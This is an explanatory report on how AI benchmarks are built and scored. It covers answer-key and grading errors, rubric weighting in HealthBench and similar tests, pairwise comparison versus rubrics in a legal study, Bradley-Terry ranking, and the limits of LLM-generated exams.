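A benchmark can grade answers wrongly even when its reference answers are correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, as one public testing suite graded them. About 30 were invalid, about 28 of them because of grading problems. Of the rest, about one had a wrong reference answer and one was ambiguous. A team that proofread only the reference answers would have missed nearly all of these faults.

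Experts rarely have time to recheck every item, so several teams use models' answers to choose which ones to review. Before the release of *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, a trial run flagged 462 suspicious items, including some on which two LLM judges gave very different marks. Experts reviewed all 462 by hand and corrected 112. The corrections included 78 revised reference answers.

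The experts' review is essential, because models often agree on a wrong answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Of 998 flagged questions, the key was wrong in 238 and right in 653. The rest were uncertain, or neither answer was correct. Changing the key to match the majority would have introduced far more errors than it fixed. Because the audit deliberately picked suspicious questions, its error rate of about a quarter does not apply to the whole question set.

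This kind of screening also misses errors in the answer key that the models also make. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged items by applying a statistical method from educational testing to answers from 114 models. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, but so were 3% of the unflagged items. A small team won't have answers from 114 models, but it can ask an expert to check a random sample of the unflagged items.

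One round of checking may not be enough. OpenAI had people filter out unreliable tasks from a coding benchmark to create SWE-bench Verified, but *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points to later evidence of faults in the filtered set. Land also traced some benchmark errors to older datasets whose labels the benchmark makers had copied unchanged.

### Holding some questions back

Developers who read the questions an application failed and adjust its instructions will raise its score on those questions, whether or not it gets better at anything else. A team therefore needs some questions that nobody uses during development. Digital Green had 11,966 questions. It kept 1,197 of them out of both training the model and writing instructions, and set aside another 1,197 for checks during development.

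The team divided the questions so that each part had a similar mix of crops and topics. Two wordings of the same question could still end up in different parts, which would make the test easier than it looks. Since the team has already grouped similar queries, it could keep each group in one part.

AIEP kept its whole set private, while Digital Green published its curated pairs, which other farm services can reuse. A team can also publish some examples and keep the rest private, if both parts cover the same topics.

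### When the answers expire

Reference answers about farming can go out of date quickly. Singh and colleagues warn that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance change within one to three years. New crop varieties replace old ones, and shifting rainfall makes planting calendars unreliable.

Outdated reference answers penalise applications that give current facts. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared models' answers with older factual benchmarks and with current information from searches. In 70% of its comparisons, the models' answers were closer to the current facts than to the benchmark's answers. Newer models were more likely to be marked unfairly because they gave the up-to-date answer more often.

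The simplest precaution is to record a source and a review date for every reference answer, so the team can find the affected items when a regulation changes. Putting a date in the question ("under the rules in force in June 2026") keeps the answer valid, but eventually the item tests knowledge of past rules instead of current advice.

After revising the answer key, a team has to score the old and new versions of its application against the same key. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam changed scores by 7 to 10 points without any change to the models, and a team that compared scores from before and after such a correction could easily mistake the difference for progress.

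### Testing what users see

A good set of questions can still give misleading results if the team tests the model through a different interface from the one its users have. Developers usually reach a model through a programming interface (API), which may lack the public chatbot's instructions and safeguards. Before the 2024 US election, a group that tested five models through APIs acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the public chatbots didn't always give the same answers.

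The ISD test in June 2026 had the same limitation. The researchers asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 replies. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, and the other five contained misleading claims. On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English replies were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The researchers reached five of the models through an API with web search switched on. Meta offered no comparable access, so they typed the questions into its chatbot by hand. They caution that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the others, and that voters who use the other five models might see different replies from those in the test.

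The difference can include things outside the reply. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that Claude's public chatbot answers election questions with a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. A test that collects only the model's text gives no credit for the banner, which may be the most useful thing on the screen.

States United used the public versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Around February 2, 2026, in the middle of the main study, Google began replacing its written summaries of election answers with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned a state's official election site, but none of the link-only replies did so in words. The researchers had also planned to test whether a user's browsing history affected the answers, but all 79 replies from the account they had prepared came after the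 change, so they couldn't separate the effect of browsing history from that of the new format.

States United's main study found no factual errors in 402 replies. This is hard to compare with ISD's much worse results because States United asked simpler questions in three states, while more than half of ISD's ordinary questions dealt with each state's particular rules. States United also found many omissions. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

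Tests run through an API are easier to repeat, but tests of the public product show what people get. Outside researchers can send a sample of questions through both and report any difference. A team testing its own application can simply use the same route as its customers. For a farm-advice line in Kenya, the team would phone the number and ask in Swahili when to plant beans.

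## Does a rubric capture what makes a professional answer good?

The agronomist's reference answer to a question on the farm-advice line might give the planting month, the spacing and the seed variety, and warn against eating treated seed. Whoever marks the line's reply has to decide how much worse it is without the variety, and whether a correct month makes up for a missing warning. A rubric can settle these questions before any replies come in, by giving each criterion a number of points.

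A marker can give an answer one overall grade or, with a finer rubric, separate grades for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, as the agronomists in the farm-advice test did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the finest rubrics "atomic", meaning that every criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer. Two markers are less likely to disagree about whether an answer names a planting month than about whether it deserves a four for accuracy.

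### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies an atomic rubric on a large scale. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test has to answer the user's final message in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians' expertise went mainly into the criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists the seven themes that the criteria cover, which include emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty.

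Each criterion describes something an answer might do and has a value from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Desirable content earns points and undesirable content loses them. An LLM judge reads the answer and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the description fits. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j z_j}{\sum_{j} \max(w_j, 0)}$$

Here $w_j$ is the value of criterion *j*, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer does what the criterion describes and 0 if it doesn't.

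Suppose a user writes that the worst headache of her life came on within a minute. An invented rubric for the reply might have these four criteria:

| The answer... | Points | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| tells her to get emergency care now | +10 | yes |
| lists other warning signs, such as a stiff neck or confusion | +6 | no |
| explains in plain words why a sudden headache can be serious | +4 | yes |
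| suggests taking aspirin first | −8 | yes |

Aspirin is bad advice because the cause may be bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse. The answer gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of a possible 20, so its score is 0.30. Without the aspirin it would have scored 0.70. A blank answer scores 0, and one that suggests only aspirin scores −0.40.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a benchmark score that is calculated by averaging the conversation scores and then clipping the average to the range from 0 to 1. The order matters because raising negative scores to zero before averaging would make a harmful answer count the same as a blank one. For example, scores of −0.40 and 0.80 average 0.20, but they would average 0.40 if the negative score were first raised to zero.

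Every conversation also counts equally, however many criteria it has. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics with 2 to 48 criteria each to mark Google's AI-written search summaries. A single mistaken verdict can decide half the score or more on a rubric with two criteria, but hardly matters on one with 48.

### What the points imply

An answer that only lists the warning signs earns 6 of the 20 points on the headache rubric, so it also scores 0.30. The other answer with that score tells the user to take an aspirin and go to hospital, while this one doesn't tell her to go at all. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends aspirin scores 0.60, twice as much as either.

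*ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring "compensatory" because good content can make up for bad. That is reasonable for small faults, but not for advice that could kill the user. *ClinConsensus* itself gives no credit to an answer that covers fewer than 10 of a case's 30 criteria. This stops a model from earning marks for thin answers, but a long answer with one dangerous sentence could still meet that minimum. To rule out such answers, a team needs a separate check for disqualifying errors, as Raschka recommends.

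The exact values are also hard to defend. In the headache example, sending the user to hospital earns two and a half times as many points as giving an explanation, and it is hard to imagine a doctor arguing for that ratio over two or four. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set the weights without giving a transparent reason for ranking one element above another, so different items may follow different standards. *GAPS* offers a rival method that derives criteria from medical guidelines, but its criticism seems fair, since nothing guarantees that a 6 from one physician means the same as a 6 from another.

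Microsoft ran into this problem when it built a test of questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The professional part of *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) has 120 questions and 5,414 criteria, about 45 per question. Experts weighted every criterion, but some rated most criteria as important while others saved high weights for the essentials. The team therefore ranks systems by the unweighted share of criteria met and reports weighted scores only as a secondary figure. Weighting raised the three tested systems' scores by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points and did not change their ranking.

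That result is reassuring for long rubrics, where no single weight affects the score much. It doesn't extend to a rubric with four criteria. The ranking of three systems is also easy to preserve when the last is more than ten points behind.

Some benchmarks, such as *Xpertbench* (2026) from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, avoid penalties by using only positive weights. A team can still cover harmful advice by reversing the criterion, so that "suggests taking aspirin first" at −8 becomes "does not suggest taking aspirin first" at +8. This changes the scores. The sample answer now earns 14 of 28 points, which raises its score from 0.30 to 0.50. A blank answer earns 8 points for not mentioning aspirin, so it scores 0.29 instead of zero.

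### With or without the reference answer in view

Rubric writers can start from a reference answer or from the question alone. *Xpertbench*, which has 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and healthcare, starts from the answer. An expert writes the task and a reference answer, a language model drafts criteria from both, and the expert or a colleague revises them. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria. Another expert in the same field then reviews each criterion for accuracy, clarity and weight, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

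This is efficient because the reference answer already contains most of what the rubric needs. But the criteria may describe only one expert's way of answering. If the adviser who wrote the reference answer to Anna's condo question preferred October, the rubric could easily include "recommends selling in October", even though January was just as defensible. *Xpertbench* reduces this risk by dropping tasks that depend on subjective preference, but this also excludes much of what professionals do.

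Shaik and colleagues used three methods to write criteria, hoping not to depend too much on any one. For some questions, experts split the reference answer into separate claims. For others, they wrote criteria independently of the reference answer, to capture what any correct response should show. For a third set, experts at one organisation wrote the questions and answers and experts at another wrote the criteria, to reduce the influence of the original author's framing.

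The results can't show which method works best, because the team used them in different fields. Independent criteria covered investor relations and financial planning, while the two-organisation method covered supply chains, manufacturing and accounting. Supply chain and accounting questions were among the hardest in the test, which may be because the subjects are hard or because outside experts write stricter criteria. Finding out would require rubrics written by each method for the same questions.

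A small team could get some of the benefit with little work. One expert lists the criteria from the question alone, then compares the list with a colleague's reference answer. The two discuss anything that appears in only the list or only the answer, since it may be an omission from the other or a matter of taste that doesn't belong in the rubric.

Benchmarks also differ in how many questions share a rubric. *PRBench* (2025) has more than 1,100 tasks in finance and law, for which experts wrote over 19,000 criteria, about 17 per task. The detailed criteria were useful because grading against them showed that models often reached their conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

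*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one rubric for each type of task. Every summary of a legal case, for instance, has to cover the same items, 26 on average, including the cause of action, the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought. Experts spent more than 10 hours on that rubric, but it serves 100 cases. The correct answer for each item, such as the remedy sought in a given case, comes from an expert's reference summary. An LLM judge compares that summary with the model's, item by item.

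The best of the 11 models tested scored only 26.8% on a measure that accounts for both missing and wrong items, although models produced some content for more than 67% of the items. They usually covered the right headings but often put the wrong content under them. A marker using only the criterion "states the remedy sought" would have given credit for a wrong remedy. To prevent this, either the criterion or the marker's reference has to specify the correct remedy.

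General criteria have the same weakness. *Health-SCORE* condensed case-specific criteria from HealthBench into 29 that apply to many conversations. This saves a great deal of writing, but a marker using a general criterion about unsafe advice has to work out that, for example, aspirin is unsafe for a particular patient. A physician writing a criterion for that patient's conversation would have already identified the danger.

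### Faults in expert rubrics

Being good at a job doesn't make someone good at writing criteria. Shaik and colleagues found that their experts reliably wrote correct answers but needed several attempts to turn them into criteria that a marker could apply. They describe eight recurring faults, and the examples here come from their rubrics:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two criteria give credit for citing the same section of a cybersecurity standard | Keep one |
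| Two claims in one | Injecting carbon dioxide is weak as carbon removal because storage may be short and because it helps extract oil | Write a criterion for each reason |
| Needless split | Separate criteria restrict "untrusted" and "unmanaged" devices to viewing | Merge them |
| Ambiguous | Downloads should be blocked | Specify sensitive documents and non-compliant devices |
| Too broad | The board's structure can limit the chief executive's power | Explain how this particular board does so |
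| About presentation | Recommendations appear as a list | Delete it, and put any format rule in the question |
| Repeats the question | The board has three members, as the question already states | Delete it |
| Demands one example | A goal of raising a success rate from 18% to 35% | Accept any measurable goal with a deadline |

These faults distort scores in different directions. A duplicate criterion doubles the penalty for one omission. If a criterion contains two claims, an answer that makes only one of them gets no credit on that criterion, while an answer that says almost nothing gets full credit on a criterion that is too broad. A language model flagged criteria that might have these faults, an expert decided what to do about each flag, and an independent reviewer repeated the check. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds.

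Other published rubrics have similar problems. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) needed trustworthy expert rubrics to test their software, which writes rubrics automatically. One of their sources was *ProfBench*, a benchmark in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting for which experts had marked over 7,000 response-criterion pairs. They left out the chemistry part after finding vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. A hedged criterion might read "ideally mentions the temperature", which leaves the marker to guess whether an answer without the temperature fails.

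In the same paper, Tkachenko and colleagues considered using the expert-written answers in HealthBench as model answers. They decided against it because those answers did not score highly under HealthBench's own rubrics.

One explanation is that a doctor writing to a patient makes the two or three points that matter and stops, while a rubric with 11 criteria favours an answer that covers everything. In that case the rubric penalises good judgement about what to leave out. Another is that the expert answers were too thin and a patient would have been better off with more information. We can't tell which is right from the low scores alone. They do show that the physicians' criteria and the experts' answers reflect different ideas of a good reply, and that a high score on HealthBench means a model is good at writing the kind of reply the criteria describe.

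A team can catch this problem early by checking that its own reference answers pass, as Anthropic advises. If a reference answer that everyone likes scores 60%, either the answer or the rubric needs revising.

HealthBench includes a check on only some of its criteria. Physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 model answers, all on 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. In the sample used in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each belonged to only one conversation. The physicians' grades therefore offer little direct evidence about most of the rubric.

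Criteria can also change once people start marking. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) named this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. The operator who writes a rubric for the pump question may not think of penalising advice to put a hand on the casing until an assistant gives it. The obvious remedy is to read a batch of real answers before finalising the rubric. If the rubric changes later, the team has to re-mark the earlier answers, as with any change to an answer key.

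### Would lawyers do better without the rubric?

Fixing criteria one by one assumes that a list can capture quality. Many professionals would say they recognise good work when they see it but can't fully explain how. An older way to use that skill is to show an expert two answers and ask which is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one thing an absolute value. Education researchers have used such pairwise comparisons to grade essays.

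Testing which method works better is hard because the researcher needs to know which answers are better before using either. Law has no obvious outside standard for this. Court results are unsuitable because a strong brief can lose when the facts are against the client. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this by deliberately creating answers of different quality and checking which method ranked them in the intended order.

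The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 tasks compiled in 2024 by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. Former lawyers at large firms wrote the tasks to resemble real work, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour or drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct points for faults such as invented content. The 30 rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria each.

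The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions applied the level to six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience had reviewed several ways of producing differences in quality and found this one realistic. The team generated 50 answers for each task at each level so that the result wouldn't depend on a single unusually good or bad answer.

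Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience marked the answers. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours, which the researchers value at $48,500.

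Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubric scores did. For each task, the team pooled all the lawyers' judgements, ranked the three levels, and calculated the rank correlation with the intended order, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for random orderings. The mean over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, against 4.73 for a rubric score.

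These two correlations overstate how well individual lawyers compared answers. In a single comparison, the lawyer chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level answer got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. This gap is real but modest, and pooling the comparisons widens it. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task, and if 17 people independently have a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

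Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Even when everyone's scores were averaged, the better level scored higher in only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on which levels were compared. Yang and colleagues explain that when lawyers compare answers, their individual mistakes can cancel out, whereas everyone who uses a rubric shares its blind spots. Adding more markers won't help if the criteria don't match the intended differences.

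In about three-quarters of comparisons between answers from different levels, both answers got the same mark on a given criterion. The higher-level answer got the better mark in 13% to 14% of all comparisons, and the lower-level answer did in 11% to 12%. Total scores varied widely, so the rubrics were not simply too easy, but this variation had little to do with the level.

Harvey supplied the rubrics and one of its staff is a co-author, so the result is hardly self-serving.

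### How much of this was length?

In 99.3% of the human comparisons in this experiment, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, and an "excellent" answer was typically twice as long as an "intermediate" one. A lawyer could have done well just by choosing the longer document, which might also help explain why the comparisons were so quick.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a follow-up in which twelve of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. The researchers kept the "excellent" answer in each pair but had the model rewrite the lower-level answer to make it the longer one. Lawyers had originally preferred the "excellent" answer in 70.3% of these pairs. After the change, they preferred it in only 43.7%, choosing the lower-level answer more often.

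A simple model separates the two influences. Let $Q$ be the advantage an "excellent" answer has for reasons other than length, and $L$ the advantage of being longer. Before the change, length helped the "excellent" answer, and afterwards it hurt by the same amount:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L = 0.133$, and adding them gives $Q = 0.070$. About two-thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss was therefore associated with length. Under the model, lawyers would have preferred the "excellent" answer 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long. The 95% confidence interval for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points, so the remaining advantage could be tiny.

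That 57% is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets of answers and the follow-up didn't include rubric scores. But they suggest that the gap between the methods might be much smaller if the answers were of equal length.

Yang and colleagues point out that preferring longer answers isn't always a bias. Legal work is often longer because the lawyer has considered more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful analysis. The experiment can't distinguish lawyers who value thoroughness from those who are impressed by length.

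Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice chose the higher level in only 55.7% of their comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%, which is another reason for caution. The senior group had just seven people, and they may have been careless, or they may have seen less value in what the model produced when told to be "excellent". In the second case, the intended order is a doubtful standard for judging either method.

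Length also affects penalties. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 mark the answers with the rubrics, average positive points rose with each level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3. Deductions rose too, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left the "excellent" answers with the lowest net score. This is likely in part because longer answers have more room for faults, and these rubrics deducted points for every occurrence. Removing the deductions helped GPT-5.4 recover the intended order but made little difference to the lawyers' scores. A team that uses penalties could cap the deduction for each type of fault, or penalize only errors that are unacceptable even once.

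### The case for keeping rubrics

The experiment tested the rubrics that Harvey supplied, and better ones might have matched the lawyers' preferences more closely. One legal research task had only two criteria. Whoever wrote them probably wanted to check whether an answer was acceptable, and by that standard two acceptable answers should get the same score even if one is more nuanced. The researchers have released the answers and judgements, so others can test whether new rubrics come closer to the lawyers' preferences.

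The answers were also unusually uniform, because one model wrote them all and all six qualities rose or fell together. Real answers tend to be mixed. A memo may analyse the law deeply but misquote the contract, and a rubric is most useful in such cases because it makes the marker check the quotation. Yang and colleagues tested mixed answers with GPT-5.4 as the marker, though not with lawyers, and comparisons kept a similar lead, at 58% against 45%.

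A comparison also doesn't show why one answer beat the other. If version 7 of an application loses to version 6 in most pairs, the developers know that something got worse but not what. Rubric scores can show, for example, that the new version stopped mentioning deadlines. Lawyers could write comments on each answer, but then somebody has to read and sort them.

Comparing answers in pairs saves less time as the number of systems grows. Three answers need three comparisons or three rubric scores, so comparisons are much quicker. Six answers need 15 comparisons, which take about 29 minutes at the median speeds, almost the same as six rubric scores. Ten answers need 45 comparisons, which take 86 minutes, against 47 minutes for ten rubric scores. Evaluators don't have to compare every pair, but they always have to compare a new version's answers with other answers, while they can score an answer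 on a rubric without a second one.

Above all, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. If both replies to the headache question suggest aspirin, the lawyer's method still rates one as better.

### Turning comparisons into a scale

Ranking many answers or systems from pairwise results takes a model of how often one should beat another. The usual choice, which Yang and colleagues also used, is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each competitor a score $\theta$ and sets the chance that A beats B at:

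$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

The model is easier to follow using strengths, where each competitor's strength is $e^{\theta}$. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in two-thirds of them. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results, because 6/(6 + 2) is 75% and 2/(2 + 1) is two-thirds. The model then predicts that A will beat C in 6/(6 + 1), or about 86%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. Real results rarely fit this neatly, so software looks for the scores that best fit all the comparisons.

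Strengths of 60, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. Only the ratios matter, so the analyst must set the scale by convention. Yang and colleagues make the scores add up to zero, which in this example gives about 0.96, −0.14 and −0.83. A positive score therefore means that an application is above average for this group, and three terrible applications could get the same scores as three excellent ones.

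The model also places all the competitors on a single scale from worse to better. Suppose markers prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its completeness and C to A for its clarity. No set of scores can represent these preferences, and the fitted ranking will hide the disagreement.

One way to give the scale a meaning is to include an answer of known quality, as OpenAI's GDPval does. Professionals in the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's work on the same task, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the model's work about half the time, they judge it roughly as good as the expert's. A manager can interpret that result far more easily than a Bradley–Terry score, and the graders need no list of criteria.

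Comparing a model's answers with a professional's requires a professional to do every task first, and the win rate depends on how good that professional's work was. The win rate also counts every loss the same, so a report that loses because of clumsy formatting lowers it as much as one that loses because of a wrong tax figure, though only the wrong figure could cost the client money.

The pump team can combine methods. An experienced operator could compare answers from the old and new versions side by side and pick the better one, then check both for a short list of unacceptable errors, such as advice to touch a running shaft.

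## Can a language model write the test?

All these methods take an operator's time. A language model can write a hundred questions about pumps, with reference answers and rubrics, in minutes. If a model writes 300 questions and an expert spends an hour checking each one, the cost falls by two-thirds, to between $15,000 and $18,000 at the rates in Mercor's advertisement. Some teams skip the check, which makes the test almost free.

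Generated questions are also new, so no model can have memorised them. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini, a much more capable model, scored 84.5%. On 100 questions the small model had not seen, it scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. A team that can generate new questions for each new model avoids ranking a weaker model first because it memorised the test.

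### From one sentence to a test

Apartsin and Aperstein's software, also called CoEval, starts from a one-line description of a task. In one trial, the task was to assess how two or more drugs interact in a given patient. A model first listed how cases can differ: four levels of severity, two mechanisms, and four kinds of patient, such as pregnant women or people with kidney disease. The software aims to cover each of the 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations at least once in a set of 40 questions. The model also listed variations in wording that should not change the answer, wrote a rubric for the whole task, and produced a question and reference answer for each chosen combination. Other pipelines then filter out faulty items.

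Working through the combinations helps cover rare cases that an expert might forget, but the resulting questions don't always make sense. To show how realistic the items are, Apartsin and Aperstein present a question about a pregnant woman who takes lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, together with oral contraceptives. The two drugs interact, but a pregnant woman has no reason to take contraceptives, and a pharmacist would ask about that first.

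### Exams that pass their own checks

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, had models write practical exams for tasks listed in O\*NET. They began with 2,058 core tasks in business and finance, computing, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessed what an exam on each task would require, and classified only 149 tasks (7%) as suitable for a practical remote exam using text and data alone, without tools. Many of the others required images, a web browser or specialist software, so a pipeline that supported those could cover more tasks.

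For each of the 149 tasks, a model wrote an overview for the examiner, instructions for the candidate, made-up material such as a company's accounts, rules for the answer format, an answer key, and a program to score the answers. The researchers told it to avoid questions that call for a justification, because those need interpretation. The answers are therefore numbers and fixed phrases, and the exams don't test the kind of prose most applications produce.

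Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 each wrote a set of exams and checked their own work. The checks looked for missing images, invented websites and exams that made no sense overall. The answer key also had to score at least 99% when the scoring program marked it. Claude produced a valid exam for 83% of the tasks, Gemini for 78% and o3 for 16%.

Depending on the field, o3 rejected between half and three-quarters of its own exams as senseless, while Claude rejected almost none of its own for that reason. This may be because o3 is a stricter checker, not because it writes worse exams. In one rejected exam, a candidate could have cut bereavement leave to an illegal two days and still received full marks, because the marking program only compared the wording with the answer key. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler inspected several of o3's rejections and agreed with them. Since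 o3 never checked Claude's exams, we don't know how many of those have similar faults.

None of these checks would catch a key that is consistent but wrong. Suppose a model writes an exam about Anna's condo and wrongly assumes the tax rule requires her to have lived there for the two years immediately before the sale. In its key, she owes tax on the whole gain, and its program checks for that answer. The exam passes because the key scores 100%, the instructions are clear, and there are no references to missing images or invented websites, but a candidate who applies the real rule loses the marks.

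Errors like this make low scores hard to interpret. The 13 models tested averaged 81.0% on calculating customers' subtotals, taxes and shipping costs, but 12.9% on calculating revenue, sales and expenses, although both are mostly arithmetic tasks for online merchants. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler attribute low scores like the second to models' weakness at precise calculation, but a faulty exam would produce the same result. They acknowledge that no human has taken the exams for comparison, and suggest that experts examine a random sample.

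The difficulty of an exam also depends heavily on which model wrote it. All three models produced valid exams for 13 of the tasks, and their average scores on those were:

| Exam written by | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score | o3's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 55.6 | 43.4 | 50.9 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 67.7 |

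The same models average 30 or 68 on the same 13 tasks, depending on the exam's author. A score of 60 on a generated exam therefore can't show that a model is good enough for the job. At best, it shows how the model compares with others tested on the same exam.

### Do the rankings match human ones?

A generated test could still rank models correctly even if its scores mean little by themselves. Apartsin and Aperstein report that CoEval's ranking of 13 models correlated at 0.95 with their true ranking. But that comparison used questions from public science quizzes that already had answer keys. The result is good evidence that models can mark short factual answers, but it doesn't test whether they can write questions. For the drug, clinical and legal questions that CoEval generated, there was no human ranking to compare with.

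CoEval also gives more weight to questions on which the models' scores differ widely. This improved the ranking on the quizzes, where the answer keys were mostly correct. On a generated test it could make the ranking worse, because scores can also differ widely when the key is wrong and only some models make the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) reduces the risk of wrong answer keys by taking every answer from a document. Its software searches the websites of regulators, licensing boards and professional societies for each occupation. GPT-4o selects a passage of one to three sentences and turns it into a multiple-choice question. In one passage, the US workplace safety agency says that concentrations of certain anaesthetic gases should not exceed 2 parts per million over a period of up to an hour, and the resulting question is about what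 a veterinarian should do about them. Another model checks, among other things, that the passage supports the answer and that only one option is correct. The finished set has 480 questions on 116 occupations.

One filter discards any question that three small models all answer correctly without looking anything up. This removes easy questions, but it also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, since the three models are unlikely to all give the same wrong answer. In the finished set, 40% of the questions had a success rate of 20% or less across the 15 models tested. But the best models scored 78% to 80% with web search and about 60% without it, so most of the keys are probably right.

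A question can have a correct answer key and still not be worth asking. One item for flight attendants is about boarding pay under GoJet's labour contract, which an attendant at another airline would have no reason to know. Two people reviewed a sample of early questions for quality, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones about 67% of the time. That isn't very reassuring, because two reviewers who each approved half the questions at random would match 50% of the time.

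Krishnan and colleagues compared their ranking with the one from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Five models appeared in both, and the rank correlation was 0.90. With no ties, this means that two adjacent models swapped places and the rest of the order was the same. A random ordering would match at least this well about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders), so the match is probably not luck. But newer and larger models beat older ones on most tests, so many other sets of hard questions would probably have given a similar order.

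The match does not hold for individual occupations. Nine occupations appear in both tests. ORQA scores average 46% in the three where models did best on GDPval, 63% in the five where they did moderately well, and 83% in the one where they did worst, nurse practitioners. Krishnan and colleagues see "directional agreement" between the results, but these figures suggest the opposite. With three to nine ORQA questions per occupation, the pattern could easily be noise. Still, an employer who used ORQA to decide which jobs to give a model could choose badly.

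### What nuclear engineering gained and lost

Nuclear engineering has an expert-written test, NuclearQA, and a partly generated successor. Some of NuclearQA's 100 questions required long answers, and experts marked the replies on a five-level scale from correct to nonsensical. Testing a new model therefore required a nuclear expert to read 100 answers.

Software can mark all 1,239 questions in *NuclearQAv2*, of which 750 are yes-or-no questions, 206 require a number, and 283 require a word or short phrase. Experts wrote some of the yes-or-no questions, and the numerical ones are exercises from a nuclear engineering textbook. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated the rest from the textbook's chapters, and people then removed unclear questions.

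The new test is twelve times as large, and anyone can run it on a new model without an expert. Its creators ran it three times on each of nine models, which would have been a lot of work to mark by hand. It also shows what a model is weak at. Mistral 7B, for example, got 52% on the short phrases but only 3% on the numbers.

The field ended up with a test that has no long answers. A typical question asks for the name of nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons (isotopes). A trainee who wants to know why a pump is vibrating needs an explanation, and none of the three formats allows one. All the questions also come from one textbook, so the test omits anything the book doesn't cover.

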